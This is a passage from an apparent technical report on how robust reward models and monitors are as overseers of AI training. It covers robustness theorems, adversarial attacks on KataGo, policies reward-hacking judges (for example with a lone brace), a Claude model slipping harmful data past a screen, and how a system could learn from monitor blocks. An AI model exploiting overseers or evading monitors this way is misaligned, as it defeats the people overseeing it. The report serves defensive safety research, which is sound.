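The best-known result on size is the law of robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved for a wide range of models. Imagine a model with p adjustable parameters that learns from n examples. Each example consists of d numbers and a label between −1 and 1, and the labels contain some random noise. If the model fits the labels more closely than the noise should allow, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

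√(nd/p)

A large Lipschitz constant means that in at least one place, a small change to the input changes the output a lot. The formula leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how far the training error falls below the noise level. It also assumes that inputs have length about 1.

Suppose 75% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1. The best possible prediction is the average vote, 0.5, which has a mean squared error of 0.75. If a model's error on many such votes is well below 0.75, it has fit them below the noise level by memorizing some of the individual votes, and the law applies to it.

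Memorizing labels takes roughly one parameter per label, but memorizing them smoothly takes about d times as many, where d is the number of values in each example. With 1,000 examples of 100 values each, a model with 1,000 parameters may fit the labels, but its Lipschitz constant will be at least about 10. Lowering it to 1 takes about 100,000 parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke prove the law by calculating how likely a smooth function is to fit noise by chance. In a simplified version of the proof, each label is randomly +1 or −1, and the function must match all of them.

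1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L before looking at the data. Under isoperimetry, a smooth function gives nearly the same output on most inputs. It can't output +1 on a sizeable share of them and −1 on another, so at least one of these outputs has a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²).
2. About half of the n labels call for that rare output. Since the examples are independent, the function fits them all with a probability of at most about e^(−nd/L²), ignoring constants.
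3. With N such functions, the chance that at least one of them fits is at most N times as large. If one rounds a model's p weights finely, the model amounts to a family of functions in which log N is roughly p.
4. The family is therefore unlikely to contain a function that fits unless p is at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives the law.

The bound is close to the best possible. A model could store every example, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, and place a smooth bump of the right height at each one. Random points in a high-dimensional space are far enough apart that the bumps don't overlap. Distillation, in which developers train a small network to copy a large one, doesn't avoid the law, because the original network's size improves the trade-off by at most a logarithmic factor.

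### Conditions and ways out

The law applies only when the labels are noisy. Without noise, even a tiny model might fit the data perfectly with a smooth function, such as one that separates two concentric spheres by distance from the centre. The law also doesn't apply if developers stop training once the error has fallen to the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter in which early stopping improved robustness. But stopping early doesn't guarantee robustness, because a reward model trained this way may still rely on thousands of weak cues to quality, which a policy can shift.

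More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, proved that training a model until its error falls below the noise level also makes it look more robust on its training examples than it is on new ones. Suppose that the noise level is 0.75, as in the example of the votes, and that training has reduced the error to 0.5. If an attack can change the model's output by at most 0.1, the error under attack is at least 0.1 higher on new examples than on the training set. A developer who tests a memorizing reward model on attacked versions of its training data will therefore overestimate its robustness.

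Isoperimetry is a strong condition on the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) instead allows any distribution of inputs in a bounded space, but its bound is only √(n/p), so one parameter per example might be enough for a smooth fit. The paper also proves a bound of order n^(1/d) that holds for models of any size and matters when the dataset is enormous and the inputs have few dimensions.

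Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, recovers the original √(nd/p) bound for many distributions with heavier tails than isoperimetry permits. The result requires a measure of the model's capacity, which is at least its number of parameters, to be at most 61 times the number of examples. Above that limit the guarantee weakens, and Peter constructs a case in which this weakening is unavoidable.

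The proof also requires weights of limited size. With unlimited precision, a single weight could serve as an index into a long list of functions, and Bubeck and Sellke describe a three-layer network that breaks the law in roughly this way. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit for two-layer networks whose units respond in straight-line segments. The proof shows that no kink in the graph of such a network's output can be much sharper than the Lipschitz constant allows, even if the weights behind it are huge. One can then count the functions instead of the weights. The result matches the original law for these networks up to one logarithmic factor.

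A monitor that only passes or blocks outputs needs a measure of smoothness other than the Lipschitz constant, because doubling all its internal scores and its threshold would double that constant without changing any verdict. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) use the average distance from an input to the nearest input with the opposite verdict. They prove that a classifier can fit noisy labels and keep this distance large only if it has on the order of nd parameters, the same number as in the original law. They also note that self-attention, the central operation in most language models, in general has no finite Lipschitz constant, which makes their version a better fit for overseers built from language models.

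### Figures for images

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with experiments on MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 handwritten digits, though they called the comparison highly speculative. Each image has 784 pixels, but the images vary in far fewer independent ways. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law requires roughly one to ten million parameters. In experiments Madry and colleagues published in 2018, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. The law came closer to these figures than the old rule of one parameter per example, though its lower estimate is still five times the size at which accuracy jumped.

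Bubeck and Sellke estimated in 2021 that a robust model for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks that researchers were then training for robustness had between 100 million and a billion. Bubeck and Sellke raised the "tantalizing possibility" that robust ImageNet models didn't yet exist simply because networks were too small.

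Two years later, Wu and colleagues read the evidence differently, noting that models with 10 to 100 million parameters could already fit ImageNet robustly. This agrees better with their own requirement of about one parameter per example. But *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) puts the best robust accuracy on new images at about 38% for ImageNet and 66% for CIFAR-10. Neither estimate of the required size explains these low figures, because a model can be large enough to fit its training data smoothly and still do badly on new data.

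### A reward model with 70 billion parameters

Suppose a reward model has 70 billion parameters, learns from a million comparisons, and receives each answer as 4,096 numbers. Then nd is 4.1 billion, nd/p is 0.059, and the law's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is 0.24. This bound rules nothing out, because typical inputs are about 1.4 apart, so any function that gives one of them +1 and another −1 already has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 1.4.

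The calculation assumes isoperimetry, sets the constants and logarithms to 1, and treats all 70 billion weights as free to change. Some developers leave the pretrained weights fixed and train only a small number of additional ones. The fixed weights don't depend on people's votes, so they don't count towards p. The right value of d is even less clear. An answer of 1,000 tokens might enter the network as 1,000 lists of 4,096 numbers, or about four million numbers, but real answers surely vary in far fewer independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke cite one study's estimate that ImageNet has an effective dimension of about 40, although each image has around 200,000 values.

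| Case, with a million comparisons | d | p | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights trained | 4,096 | 70 billion | 0.24 |
| All weights trained, every token's numbers counted | 4.1 million | 70 billion | 7.6 |
| All weights trained, low effective dimension | 40 | 70 billion | 0.02 |
| 100 million weights trained | 4,096 | 100 million | 6.4 |
| 100 million weights trained, low effective dimension | 40 | 100 million | 0.6 |

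A bound of 6.4 would mean that the score can swing from −1 to +1 over a distance of about 0.3 in at least one place. Such places could still be rare, and a policy might not be able to reach one. The bound is also reduced by a factor that depends on how far the training error is below the noise level. With the votes from earlier and a training error of 0.5, this factor is about 0.3, which lowers the bound from 6.4 to 1.8.

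The later versions of the law are no stricter when all weights are free and d is 4,096. Wu and colleagues' first bound is 0.004, and their second is about 1.003. Peter's condition fails by a factor of more than 4,000, leaving only a weaker guarantee of a few millionths. For a monitor of the same size, von Berg and colleagues' bound allows an average distance to the opposite verdict of about 4, which is no restriction because no two points on a sphere of radius 1 are more than 2 apart.

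Under most of these assumptions, large reward models therefore have enough parameters to be smooth, but training may not make them smooth. Peter describes earlier work on networks in which training changes only the last layer and leaves the others random. In that study's setting, these networks remained fragile at every size, while another kind became robust once it had about nd parameters.

### One example or many

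Robustness can also require more labelled examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which each input has d features. In one class the features follow a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s, in the other they follow the opposite pattern, and every feature also contains a lot of random noise. A single example is enough for ordinary accuracy on this task, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows with √d.

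Suppose inputs have 10,000 features and noise with a standard deviation of 6. A learner can use a single labelled example as a template and classify new inputs by how well they match it. The template is almost entirely noise, but its slight agreement with the true pattern adds up over all the features, so the classifier is right more than 99% of the time. If an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.5 and pushes each one against the template, the classifier is almost always wrong, because most of the template's weight lies on noise unrelated to the class. A classifier that used the true pattern as its template would still be right practically every time under attacks of the same size.

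More examples help because averaging them reduces the noise in the template. With 16 examples the noise falls by a factor of four, and the classifier is right about 99% of the time under the same attack. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no other method can do much better than averaging. If there are d features and the attacker can shift each by ε, any learner needs at least ε²√d / log d examples, up to a constant factor. With fewer, its robust accuracy is close to what it would get by always giving the same answer. So a hundredfold increase in the number of features requires roughly ten times as many examples, even though one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy.

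The gap depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose features are all +1 or −1 before the attack. One example is again enough if the classifier first rounds every feature to the nearer of the two values, which undoes any small shift. They think this helps explain why robustness is easier on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. Rounding does not protect text in the same way, even though words are also discrete, because a policy replaces whole words instead of shifting them slightly.

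### Limits on the extra data

The additional data need not be enormous. Bubeck and colleagues prove that if one of N candidate classifiers is robust, a learner can find one nearly as good with a number of examples proportional to log N. The noisy-template task has about 2^d possible patterns, so a number of examples proportional to d is always enough. Bubeck and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data is probably not the main reason classifiers are fragile.

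The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on how far apart the classes are. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) considers classes that a straight boundary can separate, with enough room on either side to withstand the attack. If there is only just enough room, n examples in d dimensions may leave a robust error of order d/n, while the ordinary error is of order 1/n. If there is extra room γ, the robust error is of order (Δ/γ)²/n regardless of the number of dimensions, where Δ is the greatest distance between any two inputs. When Δ is ten times γ, reaching a robust error of 1% takes on the order of 10,000 examples. With no extra room and a million dimensions, it could take on the order of 100 million. In the dosage example, a representation that puts safe and dangerous doses far apart might therefore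 also keep the number of examples needed low.

A more general guarantee uses the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of classifiers is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible combination. For example, classifiers that label a number positive if it is above some threshold, and negative otherwise, have a VC dimension of 1. They can label any one number either way, but they can't label the smaller of two numbers positive and the larger negative. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC dimension of d + 1.

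If a family of classifiers has a finite VC dimension, ordinary learning is guaranteed to produce a classifier nearly as good as the best in the family, given enough examples. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves the same for robust learning against any set of allowed changes. The number of examples in this guarantee grows with the product of the VC dimension and the dual VC dimension. For linear classifiers the two are of similar size, so a VC dimension of 100 gives a product of around 10,000. For the worst families the dual dimension is exponentially larger, and the product could exceed 10^32 for the same VC dimension.

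"Improperly" in the title means that the learner may have to choose a classifier from outside the family. For some families with a VC dimension of 1, no method that picks a single member works, even with unlimited data and a perfectly robust member in the family. The successful method trains many members on different subsets of the data and takes a majority vote. It focuses each new member on the attacked inputs that earlier ones got wrong, until more than half are right on every attacked version of the training examples.

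This procedure differs from the averaging of overseers that Gleave warned against because it builds the group so that no attacked training example fools a majority. In a related result, Montasser's thesis shows that developers can combine models that are each robust on only a small fraction of inputs, such as 10%, into one that is robust on most inputs.

Both procedures require a list or description of the changes an attacker can make. The guarantee for any set of changes compares the learner only with the best member of the family. If the attacker may replace an input with anything, the best member is one that always gives the same verdict, so a learner can meet the guarantee while ignoring its input. The theorem is also of little use for large networks. A network that can memorize any labels for some set of a million answers has, by definition, a VC dimension of at least a million, so the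 guarantee would require far more than a million comparisons.

### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

Even when there is enough data to identify a robust classifier, there may be no practical way to find it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task of this kind. They start with high-dimensional random noise and hide in it a few directions along which the two classes are far apart. In every other direction the classes look identical, and even along the hidden ones they resemble ordinary noise in their averages, variances and many subtler statistics. One additional feature reveals the label. A simple linear classifier quickly learns to use this feature, but an attacker can change it, so a robust classifier has to find the hidden directions.

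In principle, a learner can identify these directions from a moderate number of examples, for instance by trying every possibility. But Bubeck and colleagues prove that if a method learns only from averages over the data, the number of steps it needs grows exponentially with the dimension. This covers most known learning algorithms, including the gradient descent that trains neural networks. The result holds even when a classifier robust to large changes exists and the learner only has to find one robust to small changes.

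*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to all efficient algorithms under a standard cryptographic assumption. One class consists of random bit strings, and the other of strings from a generator whose secret key is a pair of large primes. Anyone with the key can tell the two classes apart efficiently, but without it no efficient learner can do noticeably better than guessing unless it can also solve a number-theory problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. As before, a feature that reveals the label makes the task easy until somebody attacks that feature.

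These tasks were designed to be hard, and there is no evidence that judging ordinary answers involves anything similar. For images, human vision is evidence against such difficulty, since people recognize objects reliably and must have learned to do so somehow. Computer code could resemble these tasks more closely. If a program does something harmful only when it receives a secret password, an overseer might read the whole program without being able to work out what the password unlocks.

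Computational difficulty can also protect the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes a classifier with many adversarial examples that an attacker with realistic computing power can rarely find. For example, an attacker with unlimited computing power might fool it on 90% of inputs, and a realistic one on 1%. Errors close to most inputs would then matter little in practice. The paper constructs such classifiers for artificial problems, and nobody has shown that reward models have this protection without being designed for it. Policies in training find exploits in reward models fairly easily.

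### Go programs

Go is a good test of whether larger and more capable systems become robust in practice, which theorems about constructed tasks can't settle. The rules decide who has won, and the best programs are far stronger than any human. In 2022 Gleave and his colleagues trained opponents against KataGo, one of the strongest programs. The opponents won 97% of their games against it, although training them took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. They were weak at Go in general, and human amateurs could beat them.

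KataGo's average strength had not protected it from attack, even though it had learned by playing against itself, which amounts to training against an opponent that is always looking for weaknesses. Its developers then added training on positions from the attack, but Tseng and colleagues trained a new opponent that won 91% of its games against the updated program. They also tried alternating between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds, and building a program with a different type of network. New opponents won 81% of games against the first of these programs and 78% against the second.

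These defences may have made attacks harder, but they did not come close to stopping them. The results are worrying for overseers because Go looks like a favourable case for defenders, who had unlimited practice games and never had to pay a person to label one. However, the attackers faced programs that had stopped learning, unlike a reward model that developers keep updating.

### Larger models

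Evidence on size itself is mixed. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, von Berg and colleagues found that wider networks had a larger distance between ordinary images and the nearest point where the classification changes, and that this distance rose along with accuracy on new images. This fits the law of robustness, although small image datasets are very different from the text that overseers judge.

FAR.AI's experiments, which began with *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, tested language models spanning three orders of magnitude in size. Making a model larger did not reliably make it harder to attack. Larger models gained more from training on attacks, and that training generalized better to new attacks. But attackers who used more computing power succeeded more often against models of every size, and when both sides used more, attackers benefited more from the increase. For a learned overseer, this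 suggests that size is most useful when combined with regular training on exploits, and that even the two together may not be enough if the policy's training grows at the same pace.

The two models that withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks in 2026 are a more hopeful sign. But it is hard to tell how much of their resistance comes from size, because monitors and the threat of account bans also protect them.

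In the lie-detector experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues, the closest test of an overseer in training, undetected deception fell from 34% to 14% with a model 405 times as large. If each further increase of that size also cut the failure rate by a factor of about two and a half, reaching 1% would take nearly three more, to a model with more than a quintillion parameters. Better detectors or better labels would almost certainly achieve this with fewer resources.

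## Which attackers the theorems cover, and whether a policy is one

Most of the theorems so far concern an attacker who makes a small change to an ordinary input. A policy can write anything, so an overseer that withstands small changes may still fail against it. On the other hand, the theorems about nearby errors assume the attacker has the best possible change and don't address how to find it. A policy has to find an overseer's errors in its own samples, and it usually learns about them only through scores.

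### Rules that real attackers ignore

Researchers questioned the focus on small changes before the debate over reward models began. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, surveyed more than fifty papers on defences and found that nearly all assumed the attacker gets a random example from the data and may alter it only within a fixed distance. They looked for a real product that someone would have to attack with an invisible change, and found none. For example, a vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, and someone streaming a boxing match illegally can crop the picture to avoid detection, since the viewers won't mind.

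They sort attackers by freedom instead, from those whose changes must go unnoticed to those who can submit anything. Some attackers in between can write anything that carries a payload, such as malware that must still work after its author has disguised it. A policy that exploits a reward model has complete freedom, since any text with a high score will do. A policy that tries to evade a monitor usually has a payload, because its output has to do something the monitor should have stopped. This gives monitors a small advantage, because they can safely pass gibberish that accomplishes nothing, while a reward model that gives gibberish a high score will train the policy to write it.

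In tests by Gilmer and colleagues, robustness to small changes did not carry over to less restricted attackers. The best defence for MNIST digits at the time had survived every attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they changed only the background, by any amount, and left the digits readable, the defended network got every image wrong. A simpler attack, which used no knowledge of the network, drew a line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

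Their simplest example is the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered examples until the classifier gets one wrong. Best-of-n sampling attacks a reward model in a similar way. In the example Tsipras and colleagues use to illustrate their theorem, the fragile classifier gets 0.13% of ordinary inputs wrong and the robust one 5%. If sixteen drafts were independent inputs of this kind, the fragile classifier would misjudge at least one of them about 2% of the time, and the robust one about 56% of the time. An overseer that gives up ordinary accuracy for robustness to small changes can therefore become easier to exploit.

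### Five attackers

A threat model for an overseer has to specify how much freedom the attacker has, what it knows, how many attempts it gets, and whether the overseer can change between attempts. Five threat models cover most of the relevant cases.

1. Small changes to a given input. The attacker receives an ordinary output and may move it by at most a fixed distance, such as three edited words.
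2. Any input at all. The attacker may submit whatever it likes, so a single error anywhere is enough.
3. Any distribution within a set distance of the starting policy. The attacker chooses a whole policy, for example any policy with a KL divergence of at most 5 nats from the starting one. What counts is the average score and the average quality of its outputs.
4. A limited number of scored attempts. The attacker may submit, say, 10,000 outputs and sees a score for each. An error that it can't find within this budget does no harm.
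5. An overseer that developers update. An exploit may work only until the next correction, so the useful measure is the total harm or the number of successful attacks. Montasser devotes part of his thesis to bounding that number.

A policy in ordinary RLHF combines several of these. It can write anything and doesn't have to start from somebody else's answer, but a KL penalty discourages it from moving far from the reference model, and it learns from a finite number of scores. The overseer also changes in online training.

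Whether the attacker or the defender moves first also matters. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender that moves second has a large advantage, because it can train on examples of the attack. The policy always moves second against a frozen reward model, but the two take turns if the reward model is retrained on fresh labels.

One theorem covers an attacker who chooses a whole policy. Skalse and colleagues proved it in 2022, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates it. A score is hackable if some change of policy raises the average score and lowers the average quality. If the policy can shift its probabilities at least slightly in every direction, the only unhackable scores are those that rank all policies exactly as true quality does and trivial scores that rate every policy the same.

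This standard is so strict that a reward model can fail it even when it ranks every answer correctly. Suppose answers A, B and C have true qualities of 3, 2 and 0, and a reward model scores them 3, 1 and 0. If a policy gives B one percentage point less often, and A and C half a point more often each, the average score rises by 0.005 and the average quality falls by 0.005. The same thing happens with even smaller shifts, so keeping a policy close to its starting point limits the loss of quality but doesn't make the score unhackable.

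But training wouldn't make this change, because moving all of that probability to A raises the score more. The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but not whether optimization would produce it. The result also no longer holds when the attacker can choose only from a finite list, such as ten finished models. Under a mild condition, some useful score other than true quality is then unhackable, though developers won't necessarily end up with that score.

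### Matching the theorems to a policy

| Result | Attacker it assumes | Does a policy in training fit? | What follows for oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off between accuracy and robustness | Shifts thousands of weak features slightly against the true label | Partly. It can shift many cues at once, but has to learn from scores which ones pay | Relying on weak cues makes an overseer exploitable, and other overseers may share the weakness |
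| Errors close to most inputs in high dimensions | Starts from a random ordinary input and finds the nearest error | No. It needn't start there, and it can't find the nearest error without a search | High accuracy doesn't rule out nearby errors, but their distance doesn't show how often a policy reaches them |
| Separated or tightly packed classes | Moves a given input by less than half the gap between classes | No. It can move much further | A robust overseer may exist, but the guarantee ends at that distance |
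| Law of robustness | None. The law limits how smooth a model can be if it memorizes noise | The law doesn't say | An overseer that is too small has a steep slope somewhere, perhaps where no policy goes |
| Extra examples for robustness | Shifts each feature of a given input by a limited amount | Rarely | The extra labels pay for protection against small changes |
| Robust learning with a finite VC dimension | Makes any change from a set that developers specify | Only if developers can describe everything the policy might write | If the set contains every output, the guarantee becomes empty |
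| Robust classifiers that are hard to find | Changes an easy feature that reveals the label | Possibly, if the policy can fake an easy cue | Training may settle on the easy cue even though a robust overseer exists |
| Classifiers that computational hardness protects | Makes limited changes with realistic computing power | Partly. Its computing power is limited, but its changes aren't | Errors that exist may be out of reach, though nobody has shown this for reward models |
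| Hackable scores | Chooses any policy in a set | Yes, for where it could end up, but training picks the route | Almost any imperfect score has some harmful direction |
| Low-stakes guarantee for online learning | Presents any series of cases while the system learns from delayed feedback | Yes, if the feedback is right and the problem is close enough to convex | Average harm shrinks over time, but one mistake can still be disastrous |

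The strongest results on unavoidable errors apply least well to a policy, because they require the attacker to start from a random ordinary input and they measure success by distance. The two results in the last rows apply better, but they concern averages over many outputs and don't prove that any particular overseer will fail.

### Errors far from any ordinary output

A policy can exploit an error far from its ordinary outputs. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested language models that judge mathematics answers by comparing them with a reference answer. One judge was about 98% accurate on a policy's ordinary answers, yet it accepted a lone opening brace, "{", as correct for 63% of problems. It accepted the words "Thought process:" nearly as often.

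Developers could make this judge immune to every change of up to fifty characters in a page-long solution, and it could still accept the brace, which differs from a good solution by far more than that. Raising the limit to a few thousand characters wouldn't solve the problem, because a great many wrong solutions are within that distance of a good one, and the judge's verdict has to change for those.

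Hendrycks and colleagues ask for learned reward functions that are robust to optimizers, and they compare the errors an optimizer finds to adversarial examples. The comparison holds for adversarial examples in the broad sense this report has used so far. Most of the literature uses a narrower definition, which requires a small change to an input the model gets right, and the brace wouldn't count under that definition.

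### Errors that training does not reach

A nearby error isn't enough to cause trouble either, because the risk depends on how easily the attacker's own search method finds it. In the concentric-sphere experiments of Gilmer and colleagues, one network had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, a rate at which geometry still allows errors close to most points. A policy that drew a billion random points from the sphere would have about a one in a hundred billion chance of hitting an error. Conversely, Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, points out there that a set of errors can have zero volume and still be easy to exploit if a simple procedure leads to it.

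Lyu and colleagues measured this for policies in training. They used GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each answer relative to the others. A flaw can yield reward only if the policy produces the pattern and the judge accepts it, so Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates and call the product exposure. With 256 answers per training step, a pattern that makes up 1% of answers and passes 60% of the time is rewarded about 1.5 times per step. A pattern that passes 90% of the time but appears once in 10,000 answers is rewarded once every 43 steps.

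They planted 14 such patterns in a small policy at varying rates before reinforcement learning began. Exploitation took hold in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six, so someone auditing the judge alone would have identified the wrong flaw in the other six.

Without planting, the policy produced these patterns in 19 of 174,760 answers, and three control runs of 300 steps led to no exploitation. At that rate, even a judge that accepted all of them would have given about eight rewards in 300 steps. The patterns that the policy did learn to use had each earned at least 234 rewards by then. This is good evidence that an overseer can have glaring errors that the policy never finds in a particular training run. It is weaker evidence about the largest training runs, which last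 longer and may turn up exploits that nobody has listed.

The training problems also affected which errors mattered. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs. The runs in each pair shared a judge and starting policy, but one trained on hard problems and the other on easy ones. Exploitation took hold in seven of the runs on hard problems and in none of those on easy ones. GRPO gives a reward more weight when it is rare in its group. If one answer in a group of eight passes, it gets a weight of about 2.5, and if seven pass, each gets about 0.35. On a hard problem, a brace that fools the judge is often the only answer to pass.

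Exposure at the start predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a second pattern later replaced the first, even though its initial exposure was lower than that of any pattern that became a first exploit. The judge accepted the second pattern more often than it accepted the first, so the second spread once the first had become common. An error that seems out of reach before training may therefore become reachable once the policy has changed.

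Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied when exploits become dominant, which they define as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers contain one. Their 325 runs trained models to write code against automatic tests with known loopholes, not against a learned overseer. Policies that exploited the loopholes more often at the start did not always reach this point sooner. Repeated runs of the same recipe also differed a good deal. When they used five real runs to predict the median step for other runs of that recipe, the average error was 24%. They also kept the loopholes the same and changed only the order and selection of problems from the same pool, and found a curriculum that trained almost twice as long before exploits became dominant.

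*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) also proves a limit on how fast a learner can find rare outputs. The limit depends on a coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which the best policy for a given reward and KL penalty raises the probability of any answer above its probability under the starting policy. If the best policy would use an exploit a third of the time and the starting policy uses it once in a billion answers, the coefficient is about 330 million. In the worst case, any method that works by sampling from the model needs about that many samples, up to a ceiling that depends on the KL penalty. The theorem covers a simplified kind of policy, but the proof applies whether a high-scoring answer is excellent or an exploit.

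Foster and colleagues describe a method that chooses which samples to have scored, and it needs far fewer scores than samples. Standard training methods don't explore in this way, so a cap on the number of scored attempts would hold them back more than it would a learner that deliberately looked for informative answers.

Partial credit can make a rare exploit much easier to find. Suppose an exploit is twenty tokens long and the starting policy writes each token with probability one in ten, given the earlier ones. The whole exploit then has probability 10⁻²⁰. Foster and colleagues show that, under stronger assumptions about the value of unfinished answers, a learner can build an answer token by token, and the relevant factor is then closer to ten than to 10²⁰. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that training mostly reinforces answers the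 base model already tends to give. That is plausible for an exploit that works only when complete, but less reassuring for invented citations or excessive length, where each small step can raise the score.

### Gradients, scores and guesswork

An attacker with gradient access to an overseer can calculate how a tiny change to each part of an input would affect the verdict. An attacker with score access sees only a score for each attempt. A deployed system may have neither kind of access, in which case it has to reason about what a monitor probably looks for. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* calls these three cases white-box, gray-box and black-box access, though many researchers also use "black box" for an attacker who can query the system.

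Reinforcement learning uses gradients of the policy's own probabilities to make a given answer more or less likely. The reward model contributes only its scores, so a policy normally has much less information than Carlini had when he attacked image classifiers.

An attacker who sees only scores needs more queries than one who sees gradients. On the spheres, a gradient consists of 500 numbers, and an attacker with score access could estimate it with 501 queries, one at the starting point and one a small step away in each direction. The search that found the hidden errors took up to 1,000 gradient steps, so imitating it would take up to about half a million queries, far fewer than the 20 million random points that had revealed no errors. However, the method needs precise scores. A monitor that answers only "pass" or "block" gives the same reply to almost every tiny change, so the attacker learns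 very little from each attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues think it may be practical to defend an unreleased system against attackers who can query it only a limited number of times.

Attacks can succeed without any feedback from the target. Gleave's team trained its Go-playing attacker against KataGo, and it won about 3% of its games against two other strong programs it had never played. A member of the team studied the attacker's strategy and tried it against one of those two programs, Leela Zero. After a few games of trial and error, he was winning frequently.

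Even a 3% success rate would be alarming in a high-stakes setting. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once over 23 attempts. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that a Claude model could get harmful training data past a screen given enough attempts.

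The number of attempts a deployed system gets depends on what happens after a failure. If developers shut it down the first time the monitor catches it, it has one attempt, however long it runs. If the monitor only blocks the output and the system keeps running, the system can learn from each block what doesn't work. Developers can withhold this information by having the monitor report suspicious outputs silently, but then the monitor no longer stops those outputs.

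## What is guaranteed when the policy can move only so far

Limiting how far a policy can move from its starting point gives guarantees that cover every error of the overseer, including errors nobody has found. The guarantees depend on how developers measure the movement and on p, the probability that the starting policy produces an output in the error set. Most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use KL divergence as the measure, according to Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A limit on KL divergence gives weak protection against rare errors.

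### Best-of-n and a KL limit

Best-of-n can return an error only if at least one of the n drafts is an error. If each draft has probability p of being an error, the chance of returning one is at most np. For example, if one in a million outputs of the starting policy is an error, best-of-60,000 returns an error at most 6% of the time, however highly the overseer scores it.

For a policy that training has moved by a KL divergence of K nats, the limit is

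share of outputs in the error set ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The proof needs one standard inequality, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use for a related purpose.

1. For any function f of the output, the average of f under the trained policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the starting policy.
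2. Let f be ln(1/p) on the error set and 0 everywhere else. Under the starting policy, e^f is 1/p with probability p and 1 otherwise, so its average is 2 − p, which is less than 2.
3. Under the trained policy, the average of f is ln(1/p) times the share of outputs in the error set.
4. That product is therefore at most K + ln 2, and dividing by ln(1/p) gives the limit.

Best-of-60,000 has a KL divergence of about 10 nats. For K = 10 and p = one in a million, the formula limits the error rate to 77%, and the exact maximum is about 76%. So at the same divergence, a general policy could produce errors more than twelve times as often as best-of-60,000.

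The two limits differ because KL divergence is an average. It is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the starting policy, averaged over the trained policy's outputs. A policy that puts 76% of its outputs in the error set has made those outputs 760,000 times as likely, a log ratio of 13.5. Its other outputs are about a quarter as likely as before, a log ratio of −1.4. The average is about 10. Best-of-60,000 can't make any output more than 60,000 times as likely, whatever the average.

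Ordinary training could produce the bad policy. With τ = 1 in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, an exploit that scores 15 points above everything else becomes about 3.3 million times as likely relative to the rest. If exploits made up one in a million outputs before training and all other outputs had equal scores, about three quarters of the trained policy's outputs would be exploits.

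If the reward model in this example is right about everything except those exploits, its average error on the starting policy's outputs is 0.000015 points, and a test on 100,000 outputs would probably include no exploits. A low error in training or testing therefore doesn't guarantee low regret, which is the gap between the trained policy's quality and the best quality achievable. Aouad and colleagues cite a related 2023 proof by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail, while a policy trained on a deliberately pessimistic reward model succeeds if the comparisons cover the relevant outputs.

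To use either limit, developers need an estimate of p. If people check 3,000 outputs of the starting policy and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that p is below one in a thousand. A p that low guarantees that best-of-10, which has a divergence of 1.4 nats, returns an error at most 1% of the time. To get the same guarantee from a KL limit alone, developers would have to hold the policy to about 0.014 nats, leaving it practically untrained. KL limits in RLHF are also averaged over prompts, so a policy held to 1 nat on average could move by 10 nats on a tenth of the prompts and not at all on the others.

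### Quantilizers

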